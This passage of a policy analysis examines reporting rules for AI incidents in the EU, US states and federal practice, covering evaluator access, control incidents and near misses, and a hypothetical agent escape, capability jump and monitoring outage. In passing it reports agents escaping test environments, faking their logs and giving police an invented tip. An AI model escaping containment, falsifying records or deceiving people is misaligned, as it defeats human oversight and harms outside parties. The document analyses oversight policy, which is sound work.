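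The model report must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Because the selection is random, the developer cannot pick the most reassuring transcripts. Ontario's health ministry had no such sample to compare with the near-perfect checklist figures its hospitals reported.

### Access by agreement

The US and UK governments each have an institute that tests frontier models, and developers give these institutes access by agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 that give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. An executive order of June 2026 also provides for voluntary tests before release, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, which relayed a Bloomberg report.

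A tester with access to the model can choose its own questions instead of relying on the results the developer selects. If the tester is a government body, the government then holds evaluation data itself and has to decide whether to pass them on. The US institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the institute has no permanent leader, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research. Congress began asking for an explanation in August.

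Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the findings to suit the industry, while others think the arrangement could bring the centre more attention and money. Developers' concern is that results they share with technical experts may reach people with other priorities. If CAISSI does not publish a result, it is as hard for everyone else to find as if the developer had never shared it.

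Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company while it develops its models. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to host them. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #197* that OpenAI was allowing "at least some form" of the arrangement. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the law require embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. An evaluator with such access could read transcripts left out of summaries and notice when the developer dropped a planned test.

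Having access does not determine whom an evaluator may tell. Four of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about the 2012 simulator result, and none reported it to the FAA. A draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress would give evaluators their own duty to report. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours to tell the department about any "imminent enumerated risk". The word "imminent" could exclude most test results, since a model that has become better at designing a weapon may not pose an immediate threat. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation and incident reporting.

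States are also introducing independent checks. Random Lengths News reports that California recently adopted laws on independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors, and that Governor Newsom has told agencies to implement them quickly. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. A compliance audit can establish whether a developer followed its own testing plan, which would help a regulator judge how much a summary leaves out.

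### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents, and defines two kinds of event.

A *control incident* occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator imposed to limit the task or maintain human oversight. It can happen during development, evaluation or use, and need not affect anyone outside the company. A *control near miss* is an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not become one.

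These federal definitions set a lower threshold than the state laws do. An agent that gets out of a test and harms nobody has caused a near miss in the ordinary sense, but the federal definitions count it as a control incident. A control near miss happens a step earlier, for example, when an agent finds a gap in the barrier around its test and staff close the gap before the agent uses it.

The definition of a control incident covers implicit policies as well as explicit ones, which matters for cases like the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had not forbidden the model to submit forms, but it clearly had not intended the model to give the police invented evidence. It is harder to say whether the tip was "significant". The three agencies list severity scores as a subject for future work, so for now each developer has to decide for itself which incidents are significant.

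An agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instructions falls outside the definition, because the agencies treat its actions as instructed. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, calls this a blind spot. The distinction helps analysts, because an agent tricked by an attacker and one that ignores its limits unprompted need different remedies. It is much less useful to the affected organisation, which has to repair the same damage in either case.

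The evidence-keeping steps are the most detailed part of the practices. According to the summary in National Law Review, the agencies ask developers to:

- preserve the model's weights, earlier saved versions, the test environment and the network logs, as far as the investigation needs them
- keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs of what each agent did, which tools it used and how it reasoned, including actions that the controls rejected
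- have humans verify the key facts, and cross-check them with models from a different family
- find out whether similar agents took part or got past the same controls.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had faked parts of their logs, so tamper-resistant records would have helped the investigators. Rejected actions are useful evidence of near misses because they show what an agent tried to do even when the controls worked.

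Developers should notify every party whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those it only passed through on the way to its target. They should give those parties' security teams timelines and transcripts, which is far more than the short description California requires in an incident report to the state. After making any legally required report, they should voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA about control incidents and near misses, and explain the unsanctioned actions as well as any damage to computer systems. They should inform the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. None of these accounts of the reporting steps gives a deadline in hours or days, so OpenAI could have waited 29 days to email Services Australia and still argued that it had acted as early as it could.

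### The White House demand for immediate disclosure

The White House took a firmer tone that month. Its Super Intelligence Force, the group of advisers that President Trump formed at the end of September, demanded immediate disclosure and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). According to Shorouk, the group did not specify the consequences.

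*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. The force also asked Emil Michael, the Defense Department's head of technology, to design the reporting process for developers. Hoefer notes that the force is looking at a wider range of events than the three agencies are, including hacks and jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety limits.

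Progress has been slow since then, although the work was described as immediate. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that Michael told the task force about progress on national reporting standards on 12 November. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reported that the administration had announced no mandatory reporting requirements by then. On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they agreed, none of which concerns incident reports: external auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

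NIST's longer-term work has no deadlines either. NIST published the findings of its May workshop on 2 November (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026) and plans to revise its main incident response guidance. MeriTalk reports that the revised guidance may include a second part on harm from a model's own unintended actions.

In November the task force also urged agencies to relax liability for cyber incidents, but accounts differ on who would benefit. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies when an AI-driven attack overwhelms their defences. Shorouk reports that the aim was to get AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the liability limits would last 12 months, with a possible extension. CNA reports that officials at the November meeting discussed legal protection for banks,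 energy firms and other critical infrastructure, which fits Geller's version better. Protecting the victim of an attack gives the agent's developer no additional reason to report it.

Congress may set deadlines before the task force does. A Senate bill would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA. A separate 2022 law will set the same deadline for operators of critical infrastructure, but Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* described the detailed rules as unfinished. In November CISA was still encouraging those operators to report voluntarily, according to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026). These rules concern cyber incidents, so they would not require anyone to report a worrying test result.

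### Three findings without harm

Suppose that in February 2027 a large developer makes three findings about a model it has not released. An agent leaves its test environment and reads public websites for an hour without changing anything. A routine test shows that the model has become much better at planning the production of a biological weapon. The software that monitors the company's agents fails for six hours overnight, with no sign that anything went wrong. The developer sells its other models in the EU, has signed the Code of Practice, and is subject to the California and New York laws.

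| Finding | Who must hear of it, and under which rule | When | Voluntary notice | What only a request would bring out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape without harm | Cal OES under SB 53, but only if the agent deceived the developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery | CAISSI and the NSA, as a control incident | In most cases, the escape itself; in all cases, the logs |
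| Sharp rise in a dangerous capability | Cal OES and the New York office, if an internal-use risk assessment covers it | In the next periodic summary, usually within three months | A government institute, if an agreement covers the model | The transcripts, and how the developer ran the test |
| | The public under SB 53, and the AI Office under the code | By the release of the model, if the developer releases it | | |
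| Monitoring outage | Nobody | No deadline | CAISSI and the NSA, if it counts as a control near miss | The outage, how long it lasted and which agents were running |

The escape comes closest to triggering an incident report, but California's rule depends on deception, so it would not cover an agent that escaped through an unsecured route without hiding anything. In New York, the developer would have 72 hours to report if the escape counted as a critical safety incident there. Under the EU rules, the absence of serious harm probably rules out a report, whether or not the exemption for research and testing applies.

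The capability result is arguably the most important of the three findings, but the federal practices do not cover it. The model did what its testers instructed, so there was no control incident or near miss. The White House demand also concerns incidents. If the developer keeps the model for its own research, the periodic summary may be the only document that mentions the result, and the developer can describe it there in a single sentence.

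No rule clearly requires the developer to tell anyone about the outage. It would be a control near miss only if the unmonitored agents created a foreseeable risk of an incident, which depends on what they were doing at the time. The three agencies ask developers to have shutdown policies for monitoring failures, according to The Vanguard USA. Nuclear plants face a stricter rule. They must report a major loss of their ability to assess an emergency to the NRC within eight hours, whether or not an emergency occurs. The finding of "no known effect" is weak reassurance, because the monitoring software is what would normally have detected an effect.

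Whether a request would fill these gaps depends on its wording. If asked about "safety incidents", the developer could leave out all three findings. A question about every period in which agents ran without monitoring would reveal the outage if the developer keeps a record of outages. The requester also needs the legal power to ask. California's attorney general can issue subpoenas, as he did to OpenAI, but a developer could contest an EU request about an unreleased model by citing the research exemption.

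### A duty based on safety claims

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, proposes a trigger that could cover all three findings. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case" setting out its claims that the model is safe. An incident would be any event that weakens one of those claims. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency could demand the information it needed to investigate the cause.

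The escape would weaken any claim by the developer that its test environment would contain its agents, and the test result would weaken any claim that the model could give no useful help with biological weapons. The outage would weaken either claim if the developer relied on monitoring to support it. Nobody would have to wait for harm, or decide whether an agent had meant to deceive, to see that a claim had been weakened.

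Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* presents this definition as a balance between missing threats and raising unnecessary alarms. It adds that staff lose time working out whether an event qualifies if the definition is complicated.

The proposal has two weaknesses, however. First, a developer that expects to report every weakened claim has a reason to claim little, or to word its claims so vaguely that no event could weaken them. An agency would therefore have to check the case before relying on it. Second, the developer writes the case just before public release, which is too late for findings made during training or about models that remain internal. Amodei's proposal for mandatory risk assessments before training and internal use could supply claims earlier.

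### Weighing a duty to report such findings

The main argument for a duty to report is speed. If a developer completes an assessment on a random day in a three-month cycle, California receives the summary about six weeks later on average and three months later at worst. A 72-hour rule would remove almost all of that delay. The warning could also reach other developers, who may be training similar models and could run the same test.

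How useful the extra time is depends on the recipient. Cal OES cannot currently order a developer to stop using a model, and CAISSI has little money and no permanent head. The AI Office can restrict or recall a model, but only once it is on the market. An early warning helps little if the regulator cannot act on it, as the warnings before the collision near Reagan National Airport showed. An early result may also be wrong, so a first notice would have to state how certain the developer is and whether anyone has repeated the test.

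The number of escape reports looks manageable. A TechRadar article counts roughly 30 cases that four companies disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party, and puts the true number at more than 80. That is about 90 disclosed cases a year and 240 in total. CISA estimates that its incident form takes 30 minutes to prepare, including gathering the information, so 240 similar reports would take 120 hours. Reconstructing what an agent did takes much longer than filling in the form, but a developer that follows the federal practices has to do that work anyway.

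Those totals are of little use for estimating control near misses, which could be far more common. If developers had to report every action that a control blocked, a single large test might produce thousands of entries. Periodic counts by type would be more useful than a notice for each event. CISA's revised form uses terms from a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques so that analysts can link attacks on different organisations. Near-miss counts would need a similar shared vocabulary, or the regulator could not add up figures from different companies.

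Capability results pose a different problem because the details can be dangerous. A transcript in which a model gives sound advice on a pathogen would help anyone who stole it. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop saw a related tension between preserving prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. A developer could report the finding, the level of capability and its confidence in the result, and let officials read the transcripts at its offices. The state would then hold fewer secrets but would depend on the developer to keep the evidence intact.

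The risk that a candid report will become evidence in court also affects how companies investigate. National Law Review advises companies to have lawyers direct their investigations where appropriate, so that legal privilege protects the findings. This is ordinary advice for a company that expects to be sued, but it could let the company withhold its best analysis of a near miss if that analysis is later requested. A duty to report could reduce the problem by listing the facts that a developer must disclose even if its lawyers supervised the investigation.

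The economic objection is that developers will test less if they must report what they find. It applies more strongly to capability tests than to escapes, which happen whether or not the developer is looking for them. A reporting duty would be more likely to reduce testing in California than in the EU, because the EU already requires evaluations of models with systemic risk, while California mostly holds developers to plans they have written themselves.

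A duty to report escapes could also discourage monitoring. Requiring developers to report monitoring outages would counter this, because they would have to disclose the hours when nobody was watching. A developer could still choose monitoring software that never goes down but rarely detects anything. Someone outside the company would have to test the software to catch this, for instance by staging an escape and checking whether the alarm goes off.
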